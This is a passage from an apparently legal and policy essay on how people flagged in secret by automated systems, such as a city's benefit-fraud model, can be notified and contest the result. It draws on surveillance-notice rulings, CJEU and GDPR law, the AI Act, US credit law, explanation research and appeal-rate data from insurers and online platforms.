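The court ruling that most clearly rejects permanent secrecy is the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *AmaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism NPC and Another v Minister of Justice* (2021). The centre and its managing partner, the journalist Stephen Sole, challenged the country's interception law, known as RICA, which made it a crime to tell people that their communications had been intercepted, even after the interception had ended. The minister of police defended this ban, arguing that the constitution gave nobody a right to be notified.

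The court had evidence of abuse. Police officers wanted to tap the phones of two journalists who were investigating police corruption. They told the judge responsible for approving interceptions that the numbers belonged to people suspected of bombing cash machines. The judge had no real means of checking the story and approved the taps. The journalists could have refuted it at once, but the law ensured they would not hear of it. In another case, the inspector-general of intelligence found that intelligence officers had fabricated emails they claimed to have intercepted.

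The majority held that RICA was unconstitutional because it did not provide for notice after surveillance. It said that notice should be the default, and that the authorities should have to persuade a judge in each case that notice must be delayed. Justice Madlanga, who wrote the judgment, could not conceive of a legitimate reason to keep past surveillance "a secret in perpetuity". The court expected notice to let people seek a remedy and to deter officials, who would know that their targets would eventually find out.

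This ruling is a strong precedent for disclosing that surveillance took place. It is a weaker answer to the argument that notices would reveal methods, because the court noted that none of the ministers had offered a cogent reason for permanent silence, and nobody appears to have argued that each notice would reveal part of a calculation still in use. But a letter disclosing only that an investigation took place reveals little more about the city's model than a South African notice reveals about wiretapping, so the court's reasoning also applies to the first of the three disclosures.

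The court gave parliament 36 months to change the law and wrote a rule to apply in the meantime. The agency had to notify the target in writing within 90 days of the end of the interception, and then confirm to the judge that it had done so. If notifying the target would endanger the purpose of the surveillance, a judge could postpone the notice by up to 90 days at a time and two years in total.

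Parliament passed a bill in December 2023, but President Cyril Ramaphosa sent it back in November 2024. According to The Presidency's *President Ramaphosa refers RICA Amendment Bill to National Assembly*, the bill allowed notice to be suspended indefinitely without review, so some people might never learn of their surveillance. The temporary rule had lapsed when the deadline passed on 3 February 2024, although the president's advisers had assumed it would continue until the new law was in place.

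In *President of the Republic of South Africa v Speaker* (2025), the court restored the rule on 25 July 2025 until valid legislation takes effect, after South Africa had gone almost eighteen months without a duty to notify. Acts Online's *Legislative Delay for Protection of State Information and RICA Amendment Bills* (2025) reported that, at the end of 2025, the responsible parliamentary committee had not met for several months to discuss the bill. The two-year limit therefore still depended on a court order.

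### Disclosing the essence of the grounds

Authorities can give a partial explanation of a decision. The leading case on partial disclosure in EU law is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived lawfully in Britain for fifteen years and had eight children with his British wife. In 2006 the British government refused him entry on security grounds. He appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a court that can hear secret evidence.

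The commission dismissed the appeal. It found that ZZ had taken part in terrorist activities in 1995 and 1996, but gave its reasons only in a closed judgment that he could not read. It acknowledged that he had learned little of the case against him. He could respond only to allegations he had been told about, such as those concerning stays in Italy and Belgium and large sums of money, and the commission found his account of these credible to some extent.

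The CJEU held that an authority must prove that disclosure would harm state security, and that courts may not presume its reasons to be valid (paragraph 61). Even when disclosure would do harm, the person must learn the essence of the grounds (paragraph 65). The evidence can stay secret if disclosing it would, for example, endanger someone's life or reveal investigative methods (paragraph 66). The court must then consider whether the secrecy makes that evidence less convincing.

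This distinction between grounds and evidence suits the fraud model, where the second adult in the housing file is the ground and the points are part of the method. Disclosing the ground would do the city little harm, although a few fraudsters would learn which entry gave them away. Claimants would have to rely on a summary from the office that investigated them, and the summary might be too vague to answer. If an authority refuses disclosure without good reason, the court judges the decision only on the material the person has seen (paragraph 63), so the authority may lose its case.

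*ZZ* does not oblige the city to write to anyone whose file it has closed. ZZ knew that Britain had refused him entry, and the judgment interprets EU rules on the free movement of citizens. If some other rule requires a letter, the judgment can guide what the letter contains.

The Venice Commission's *Report on a rule of law and human rights compliant regulation*, a study of spyware by the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, surveys national rules, including those of Greece. Greeks who suspect surveillance must wait until three years after it ended to ask about it. A committee of three may then confirm that the state intercepted their communications and for how long, but it never discloses the reasons, not even their essence. According to the survey, it is doubtful that people who receive such an answer have enough evidence to go to court.

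### Lawyers who may see the file

In ZZ's appeal, two special advocates represented his interests in the closed hearings. Special advocates are lawyers who may see the secret material, question witnesses and argue that the government should disclose more. They could talk to ZZ freely until they received that material. After that, they needed the commission's permission to communicate with him about the case, and the government could object. He could still write to them through his own lawyer, but without permission they could only acknowledge receipt.

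These restrictions make special advocates a poor remedy for a wrong housing entry. An advocate would see the name of the supposed second adult but could not ask the claimant whether that person still lived there. Special advocates are better suited to examining the weights, because an advocate with technical help does not need to consult a claimant to ask why the model gives 15 points for being under 30.

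The drawback for claimants is that they do not choose their representative, who under the British rules is not responsible to them. The city would have to pay for the advocates and trust more people with its secrets. It could not realistically appoint two for each of 2,000 claimants, but it could appoint a few to examine the model for everyone. Austria has a comparable permanent office in criminal investigations, the legal protection officer. According to the Venice Commission, this officer is independent and can inspect the results of certain covert measures, appeal against their authorisation and request the destruction of material.

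### Deadlines and outside review

Some countries set fixed periods for notification, which can be either a deadline or a minimum wait. South Korea requires prosecutors and intelligence agencies to notify people in writing within 30 days of the end of a wiretap. Belgium requires notice of certain intelligence methods only after more than ten years, and even then only if it would not harm an intelligence investigation or relations with other countries.

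A firm deadline will force the authority to send some letters while they can still harm an investigation, since an inquiry into a fraud ring may well take more than two years. Claimants are also harmed if an office treats the maximum delay as its normal waiting time, because the model can keep flagging them before they are notified.

Independent review of each delay is more flexible. In Denmark, a court decides at the request of the police whether to delay or omit a notice. The authority has to apply with reasons in every case, and claimants have to accept a decision made without them. The judge usually hears only one side, as the South African judge did when the police lied about the journalists' phone numbers. Ramaphosa wanted the new law to include safeguards against this problem when agencies apply to suspend notice.

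The Constitutional Court of South Africa suggested that parliament could also require a judge to review every interception on paper, automatically, after the target had been notified, because most South Africans cannot afford to sue. This would cost claimants nothing, but it would require more judges.

Review works best when the reason for delaying notice can change. A judge who postponed a letter because of an open investigation can ask three months later whether the investigation is still open. If the reason is that the city still uses the model, it will still apply at every review while the model stays in use, and even a conscientious judge may keep approving the delay. The Venice Commission reports that notification by Estonia's security services mostly does not work, because the authorities regard the dangers of notice as exceptional circumstances that justify silence.

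South Africa's High Court first proposed a rule with this weakness. After three years of delay, a panel of three judges would have decided each year whether to postpone notice again, with no final limit. The Constitutional Court later set a two-year maximum, which is better for a model in permanent use because it applies even when the reason for secrecy never changes. The city could still withhold the points for as long as it uses the model, provided that someone independent examines them, but it would have to tell each flagged claimant about the investigation within two years.

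## What the notice must say

Once the reasons for secrecy no longer apply, the city still has to decide what to put in the letter. Suppose each of the 2,000 flagged claimants receives this:

> We used an automated system to help us assess your benefit claim. The assessment is now complete. Our privacy statement explains how we process your personal data.

Everything in the letter is true, but the same words would fit a routine check of all 100,000 claims, so the recipients cannot tell that the city suspected them of fraud or that an investigator read their bank statements. Most people would not act on the letter, and the 500 claimants with a wrong entry in the housing file have no reason to think of that file.

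To object, claimants need to know that the model flagged their claim and what happened next. They have to appeal if the city stopped their payments, but only have to get the data corrected if an investigator closed the file. They also need both the data the city used and the reasons for the flag, because the data alone could leave them hundreds of entries to check, and a reason such as "household circumstances" doesn't tell them which entry is wrong. They also need the deadline and the name of the body that can act on an objection. A claimant who writes to the benefits office about the housing file may learn only after the deadline that another department keeps it.

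### What the city must volunteer under the GDPR

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR list what organisations must tell people without waiting for a request. Article 15 lets people ask whether an organisation processes data about them and obtain a copy of the data, along with some further information. The organisation normally has a month to answer.

| What a claimant needs to know | What the city must volunteer | What the claimant can request |
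|---|---|---|
| That the model flagged them | Only that automated decisions take place, if Article 22 covers them | The flag and the score, as part of their data |
| What happened as a result | The expected consequences in general, if Article 22 covers the decision | Records of the investigation that contain their data |
| The data used | Categories of data and, for data from elsewhere, the source | A copy of the data |
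| The reasons | The logic of the system in general, if Article 22 covers the decision | How the system used their own data, if Article 22 covers the decision |
| The deadline for an objection | Nothing | Nothing |
| Whom to address | The city's contact details and the right to complain to the data protection authority | The right to complain to the data protection authority |

Article 22 covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone, and it is uncertain whether the city's flags qualify. The right to a copy of the data applies either way, so a claimant could obtain the housing entry even if a court found that investigators made all the decisions. A national law could restrict this access, for example to protect an investigation.

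Nearly everything about the individual claimant is in the last column, so flagged claimants would have to suspect something before they asked for it. One request would not be enough, because the answer covers only what the city holds at the time. If a claimant asks in February and the model flags them in March, the February answer will not show the flag. They would have to ask again after every monthly run, and the city may refuse or charge for excessively repetitive requests.

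People may not learn that Article 22(3) lets them contest some automated decisions, because the GDPR does not expressly require organisations to tell them. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) pointed out this gap before the regulation applied. Where Articles 13 to 15 mention automated decisions, they refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not paragraph 3. The omission looks deliberate, because an earlier draft would have referred to the whole article.

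### Information that does not help anyone object

Wachter and colleagues also criticised the GDPR more broadly for not explicitly linking its information duties to the right to contest a decision. On their reading, even a request under Article 15 did not entitle people to an explanation of a particular decision. Nor did an organisation have to identify the records that most influenced a decision, so someone looking for a mistake might have to check tens of thousands of entries.

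The GDPR also does not specify how a contested decision must be reviewed. A person could decide the case again, with or without the algorithm's help. A person could also check the input data before the algorithm decides again, or the algorithm could decide again with nobody involved. If a person makes the new decision, it is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 does not protect the claimant against it. For a wrong housing entry, the most useful procedure is to have an official correct the entry before the model calculates a new score.

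To give people something they could act on, Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the result to change. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The bank does not have to explain how its model works.

A notice that gives only one counterfactual can leave out an error in the person's file. The claimant in the points example who scored 65 received 40 points for a false second adult on file and 25 for an earlier overpayment. Removing either would bring the score below the threshold of 60. A program that looked for the smallest change in points would report only the overpayment, which really happened, and not the false entry. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals because the smallest change is not always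 the most helpful one.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: a contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) has made part of this criticism out of date. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more, and lost in October 2019.

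CK won her case but did not get an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, nevertheless considered the company had told her enough.

CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that she needed at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

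The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the right to information about an automated decision under Article 15 of the GDPR is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision (paragraph 55). People have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it reached in their case (paragraph 57). The ruling links the right to information to the right to contest, which Wachter and colleagues could not find in the GDPR's text, but it does so only for decisions under Article 22.

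A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company also cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that the system is too complex. The CJEU suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough (paragraph 62), which amounts to a counterfactual explanation, although the court did not use that term.

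Most people will learn more from such an explanation than from the expert's formula, but they cannot use it to check whether the company is telling the truth, and CK had good reason to doubt it was. The CJEU partly addressed this concern by requiring the company to explain any difference between the assessment it actually used and the score it disclosed to her.

Austrian law had generally ruled out access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Less than two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade association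 about the ruling.

If the city had bought its model from a company, a court could use this procedure to examine the points without necessarily showing them to claimants. But somebody has to start the dispute, and CK knew she had something to ask about because the phone company had turned her down.

The CJEU also noted that data an organisation generates itself, such as a score, fall under Article 14, which covers the information organisations must volunteer. But a privacy statement that mentions fraud scores can satisfy Article 14, so the city still does not have to announce every flag.

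### Systems that change their own criteria

An organisation can explain a result only if it can find out how the system reached it. The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned an EU directive under which national authorities check airline passengers' booking data against databases and "pre-determined" criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official reviews every match.

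In paragraph 194, the CJEU held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that such technology is so opaque that it might be impossible to tell why a program had picked out a particular passenger. The official's review would then achieve little. The passenger might lose the right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because it is hard to show that a result was discriminatory without knowing what produced it.

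How far this ban reaches is debatable, as a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog notes. Engineers can train a model once and leave it unchanged until a human approves a new version. Such a model does not alter its own criteria, but it may be just as hard to understand as one that does. The ban also depends on the wording of the passenger data directive, so it does not cover the city's benefits model. But claimants could raise the concern about remedies against any opaque system to which the Charter applies.

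The part of the judgment that is more useful for deciding what a letter must contain sets out two stages. While people are deciding whether to sue, the authorities must ensure that they can understand how the criteria and programs work, but need not reveal the criteria themselves (paragraph 210). Once a case reaches court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The person concerned must be able to do the same, except where state security is threatened (paragraph 211). If the city followed this approach, it could leave the points out of its letters but would have to disclose them in court, since benefit fraud is unlikely to threaten state security.

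By then the city may no longer be able to reconstruct what happened. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) argues that a reviewer needs a record of the inputs and the relevant circumstances at the time. If the system adapts, the reviewer also needs the version that made the decision. If the city updates both its model and the housing file in April, nobody can properly check a flag from March unless the city has kept the old versions.

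Aler Tubella and colleagues also point out that an explanation of a result does not reveal whether the organisation followed its rules. Suppose the city's rules forbid using housing entries that nobody has confirmed for two years. "The file lists a second adult" would fully explain the flag, but the claimant would also need the date of the last check to find out whether the city had broken its rules.

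### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a right to an explanation even where a human made the final decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

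If investigators wrongly stop the payments of 50 of the 500 claimants, those 50 could use this right, provided the fraud model counts as high-risk and they learn that a model was involved. The other 450 received no decision about their payments, so they would have to argue that the choice to investigate them was itself a decision with significant effects.

Article 86 has the same defect as Article 15 of the GDPR for covert decisions, because people have to request the explanation. Exceptions in EU or national law can remove the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An explanation of the "main elements" of a decision also need not include a copy of the data.

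Even the date when Article 86 starts to apply is open to argument. The article is outside the chapter whose duties for Annex III systems begin in December 2027, so as written it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it depends on a system being classed as high-risk, and an organisation could argue that nobody can rely on it until the rules for that class take effect.

### Specific reasons in American credit law

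American credit law comes closer to giving people what they need. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The lender must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty is the same whether an employee or a model made the decision, so no one has to establish how much a human was involved.

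A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that refuses credit because of a credit agency's report to name the agency and tell the applicant about the rights to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. An applicant who has never missed a payment, but whose notice gives "late payments to other lenders" as a reason, then knows which entry to look for and where to find it.

These duties apply only after a refusal or some other unfavourable decision. A lender that secretly checks a customer for fraud and finds nothing does not owe them such a letter, so the American rules would help the 50 claimants who lost money but not the other 450.

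In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI in a California court over its software, which rates candidates for employers. They argued that the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and that applicants didn't know about them and had no chance to correct them. Eightfold denied the allegations and said it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

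If the applicants are right, an employer has to give candidates a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. This is earlier than a lender's notice, and it lets a candidate correct a mistake while the job is still open. But the argument depends on an outside company supplying the report. An employer that rated candidates with its own software and records, as the city does with its claimants, would largely escape these duties.

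### Why an explanation may not be enough

Even a clear and truthful explanation does not always give people grounds to overturn a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from "recourse", which means treating the decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a better result. An explanation that living alone would change the result does not help a claimant who already lives alone.

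Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. In their notation, the city flags a claimant if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data on file, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability of fraud, and τ is the city's chosen threshold. The evidence justifies the flag only if p(x) > τ, where x is the correct data and p is the true probability of fraud among people with those data. A flag that fails this test is wrong on the evidence. One that passes can still be wrong about the person, because some innocent people have the same data as fraudsters.

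Common explanation methods do not establish either kind of error. Suppose an explanation shows that the model raises the scores of claimants like this one when they report their income on time, which contradicts common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if common sense is right and the explanation is sufficiently accurate, such a conflict shows only that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere among similar cases. The flag against this claimant may still be correct. Since most models make mistakes somewhere, the city would have little reason to withdraw it.

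They reach a similar conclusion about counterfactuals. The counterfactual about the second adult is still useful because it directs the claimant to the entry that determined the outcome, but the claimant wins the argument by showing that the entry is false.

Freiesleben and colleagues count false data among three kinds of evidence that should persuade an organisation, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. If the correct data would have led to a different result, the organisation can defend the decision only by doubting its own model. The researchers therefore propose telling people which data the organisation used and letting them test a limited number of alternative inputs. In fraud detection, such tests would also help people who want to avoid detection. The city could instead rerun the model itself with the corrected entry and report the result.

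People may also have relevant evidence that the model has no input for. Suppose the second adult does live at the address but is a paid carer who sleeps in the spare room. The suspicion is then wrong even though the housing file is correct. People should be able to submit such evidence, but an official has to judge it because the model can't.

The third kind is predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give different results for the same person. Building a model involves many choices, some as arbitrary as the random number that starts the training. For example, the 25-year-old claimant with an earlier overpayment and a new address has exactly 60 points. Another version of the model might give 10 points instead of 15 for being under 30 and be just as accurate across all 100,000 claimants. This claimant would then have 55 points and would not be flagged.

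Freiesleben and colleagues propose training a random sample of such models and telling people how the sample splits in their case. Suppose six out of ten models flag the claimant and four do not. If the evidence justifies a flag, the four are wrong, and if it does not, the six are wrong. A model picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this claimant. In general, the minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares:

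θ = min(share of models that flag, share of models that do not)

This calculation assumes that the data are correct and that the city has no good reason to prefer its own model to the others. A small sample of models also tends to understate disagreement. If 60% of all suitable models would flag someone and the city trained only two, the two would agree 52% of the time, and the city would then estimate no uncertainty. On average, the estimated uncertainty would be 24% instead of 40%.

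The figure could even harm the 500 claimants with a wrong housing entry. All ten models would use the same false entry, and if all ten flagged the claimant, the flag would look well founded. The figure is also weaker evidence against an investigation than against a refusal of benefits. In the example, only 300 of the 2,000 flagged claimants are committing fraud, so the city already accepts that it will investigate many innocent people, and it could reply that a flag is only a reason to investigate.

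Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence, based on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and the right to express one's view. For predictive multiplicity, this goes beyond what the CJEU has decided. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU required an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied and did not mention other models it could have used. Their proposal also works best when both sides want the right answer. They leave open how it should work when some people have an interest in deceiving the organisation, as is normal in fraud detection.

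### A letter that claimants can answer

A claimant with the false second adult and the earlier overpayment could do much more with this letter than with the one at the start:

> **10 April. Reference 48213.** On 1 March our fraud model selected your claim for investigation. An investigator read your bank statements for December to February and found no evidence of fraud. We closed the investigation on 28 March, and your payments have not changed. The model selected your claim mainly because the city's housing file lists a second adult at your address since 2019. It also counted an overpayment from 2022, but it would not have selected your claim without the second adult. If no second adult lives with you, you can tick the box on the enclosed form and send it back. We will then check the entry with the housing department, recalculate your score and write to you within a month. You can ask for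 a correction at any time, but the model next runs on 1 May and may select you again if the entry is still there. If you believe we should not have investigated you, you can object to the benefits appeals board by 10 May. You can also ask us for a copy of your data or complain to the data protection authority.

A suspicious claimant who received the first letter could request a copy of their data, wait a month and search it for something odd. From this letter, the claimant can recognise the mistake and return a form. An adviser who has never seen the file could help, because the letter gives the date of the model's run, the decisive entry and the office that will deal with it. An official still has to check who lives there, because a claimant with a hidden partner could tick the same box.

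The letter does not name the second adult. The name would make the mistake even easier to spot, but it is another person's data, and claimants can spot the mistake without it because they know whether anyone lives with them. The letter also omits the points, although it reveals that the housing entry decided the outcome.

The 50 claimants who lost their payments need a different letter. It should begin with the decision to stop the payments and the deadline for appealing, because a claimant who only returns the form may get the housing file corrected and still receive no money.

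The form would not help the 25-year-old, whose file contains no mistake. This claimant would need the paragraph about the appeals board, and the board would need the power to examine the points.

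## How many people contest, and what that corrects

Even a letter with a tick-box form corrects nothing until somebody sends the form back. How many of the 500 wrong housing entries the city corrects depends on three shares, which multiply:

share of errors corrected = share notified × share of those who contest × share of those who succeed

Suppose the city notifies 16% of the 500 claimants, the share of wiretap targets that the German authorities decided to notify in 2022. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that 5% of the notified claimants contest the flag and half of those challenges succeed. The city then notifies 80 people, 4 of them contest and 2 win. That corrects 0.4% of the errors, and the records still wrongly show the other 498 claimants living with a stranger.

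### When two wins are enough

As a way of repairing 500 files one by one, this is close to useless. But the 500 claimants share a single error, and the city only has to find out about it once. Each claimant has a 0.4% chance (0.16 × 0.05 × 0.5) of being notified, contesting and winning. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one claimant exposes the error is

1 − 0.996^500 ≈ 87%

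So at these rates the city has a good chance of discovering that the housing file is out of date, even though almost nobody's file is corrected. This works only for errors that many people share. The chance would be 18% if the old entries affected 50 claimants, and about 2% if they affected five.

The letters' chances of being sent may well not be independent, because the city might defer them all for one reason, such as the model still being in use. If there is a 16% chance that the city sends all 500 letters and an 84% chance that it sends none, it still corrects two errors on average, but the chance that anybody exposes the shared error falls from 87% to 16%. A city that has to hold back most of its letters would therefore do better to release a random few early than to hold them all until the same day.

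Quiet settlements do similar damage. An official who receives the form can delete the second adult from that claimant's record, apologise and close the complaint. The official may do this without bad intentions, because it is the quickest way to finish the job. If only one win in ten leads somebody to check the housing file, the 87% falls to 18%. A tribunal ruling that binds the city in only one case can have the same effect, even if the tribunal clearly explains what went wrong.

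The city can also learn from complaints before any of them succeed. If it notifies the other 1,500 flagged claimants at the same rate and they contest just as often, they will send in 12 complaints. The office will then have 16, four of which dispute the same file. An official could spot this by sorting the complaints by the data they dispute, but probably won't when sorting by surname.

### Appeals against decisions people know about

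The 5% and the 50% should be compared with real cases. There is little data on covert measures, although in Germany only three lawsuits over past wiretaps were pending in a year when the authorities decided to notify 187 people. Health insurers and online platforms publish far more data, but their decisions were generally not covert, since patients and users normally learned that they had lost something. Their figures therefore only suggest what might happen after people receive a letter about a secret flag.

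More than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, belong to private plans known as Medicare Advantage. These plans often require approval before treatment. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, so appeals changed about 9% of all refusals.

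People who buy their own insurance on the federal website HealthCare.gov appeal much less. In 2024, their insurers denied about 85 million claims from in-network doctors and hospitals. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts at least 262,982 appeals, or 0.3% of those denials. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials appealed, so appeals changed about one denial in a thousand.

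The two groups were contesting different things. A refused approval blocks a treatment that a doctor has ordered. The HealthCare.gov figures concern bills for care the patient has already had, and a quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denying them were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. Few people would appeal when a duplicate is rejected. The 0.3% is therefore a poor guide to how many people with a real grievance complain, but it shows how low the appeal rate can be.

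Appeal rates vary widely even under the same rules. Members of Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans appealed 1.6% of refusals, while members of CVS Health's plans appealed 19.9%. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* attributes the small number of appeals partly to patients' difficulty understanding the statements insurers send them. A patient who loses an appeal to the insurer may be able to ask an independent reviewer to reconsider the refusal, but in a 2023 survey only 34% of people with marketplace insurance knew of this right, and enrollees took 4% of lost appeals further.

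The Digital Services Act requires platforms in the EU to let users complain about moderation decisions free of charge. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. The Commission does not say what share of all moderation decisions users contested.

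Complaint rates can be roughly estimated for individual platforms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million statements of reasons that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025, including 169 million from TikTok and 52 million from YouTube. For the same months, Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post based on the platforms' official reports, lists 15.4 million complaints at TikTok and 7 million at YouTube. That is about 9 complaints per 100 decisions at TikTok and 14 at YouTube. TikTok reversed 46% of the contested decisions and YouTube reversed 10%.

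The actual contest rates are probably somewhat lower than these percentages, because users can also complain when a platform refuses to remove something they reported, and such a refusal may not appear among the statements of reasons. Trujillo and colleagues also found substantial inconsistencies in the data of all eight platforms, so a difference of a few points between two platforms means little.

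The table below applies each pair of rates to the city, which still notifies 80 of its 500 claimants. The last column again assumes that the claimants' chances are independent and that the city investigates the cause of every win.

| Source of the rates | Share contested | Share of those reversed | Wins among the 80 | Chance of exposing the shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 5% | 50% | 2 | 87% |
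| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 7.4 | 99.9% |
| HealthCare.gov denials, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1 | 8% |
| TikTok, second half of 2025 | 9% | 46% | 3.4 | 97% |
| YouTube, second half of 2025 | 14% | 10% | 1.0 | 65% |

The city's own rates could lie outside this range. They could be lower because 450 of the 500 claimants kept their money, and people who have lost nothing have little reason to spend time on a complaint. But ticking a box takes less effort than an insurance appeal, and the claimant can be sure of the facts, so the rates could also be higher.

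### What a high success rate means

The 80.7% reversal rate covers only the Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed, so it doesn't mean that four out of five of all refusals are mistakes. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and KFF points out that the first request may simply have lacked a document. Even if every reversal counts as an admitted mistake, the true error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all the refusals that nobody appealed were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

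*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) proposes a method of this kind for platforms, using decisions reversed after complaints to put bounds on the quality of their moderation. It also prohibits pooling different categories of decisions. The city has good reason to follow that rule, because the success rate for all complaints about the fraud model might look unremarkable even if nearly every complaint about the housing file was justified.

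A reversal rate can also mislead because of how the complainants won. Users unhappy with a platform's answer can turn to an independent dispute body. By Maynard's count, these bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025, 85.5% of them against the platform. Maynard describes this as users prevailing "almost six times out of seven".

The largest part of that success may not reflect any review of the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, breaks down more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre could not judge the case and found for the user by default. When it reviewed the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Its decisions do not bind the platforms, and it still lacks consistent information on whether platforms carry them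 out.

Users with suspended accounts fared worst. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but saw the relevant content in fewer than 150. For the other users, a formal win may have changed nothing, and nobody found out whether the suspension was a mistake. Similarly, if the city lost complaints because it had deleted the March version of the housing file, claimants would win without anyone learning whether the decision was wrong, and the win might change nothing for them.

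The reviewed cases were more useful because a few thousand disputes were enough to point to particular rules that the platforms may be applying badly. The centre disagreed with the platforms' decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech in 70% of cases, and with their decisions to remove posts under their rules on restricted goods in 65%. An outside body can see such patterns when it receives many complaints, which is a reason to send the city's claimants to one appeals board rather than several.

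### Do people contest a machine's decision less?

A letter that mentions a fraud model might provoke more or fewer objections than one that mentions only an investigator. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, ran six experiments with 2,794 participants on how people react to decisions about themselves. In the first, business students imagined being interns who had a dispute with a colleague over credit for a project. Some read that a human resources manager had decided against them, others that an AI system had. Those who read about the AI system rated it 0.72 points fairer, on a seven-point scale, than the others rated the manager. When the decision went in the students' favour, the ratings did not differ significantly.

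In a second experiment, 421 American adults imagined a dispute over a bonus. Among those who read that they would not get it, the AI system again seemed fairer than the manager, by 0.53 points, and this made them more willing to accept the decision. Participants generally saw AI as unemotional and therefore less biased. When the researchers reminded people that AI can reproduce human biases, its advantage shrank.

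In a later summary of the research for managers, Chao and Choi (2026) wrote that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" a negative decision by AI. That goes further than the experiments, which measured how fair and acceptable people found a decision, how committed they felt to the company and, in one case, how well they performed afterwards in a clicking test. People can find a decision unacceptable and still not appeal, as apparently happens with most patients who are refused a treatment.

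Other research suggests something similar, though less clearly. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) had 382 people work in a custom version of the video game Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or both. Workers under AI put up with lower pay. Ten Rotterdam School of Management studies found that customers were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by an employee, but that who rejected them made less difference.

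People do want a right to appeal, whether or not they would use it. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical hiring systems. Participants were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered human review after a rejection, and 28.5 points more likely if it wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants rather than 30%.

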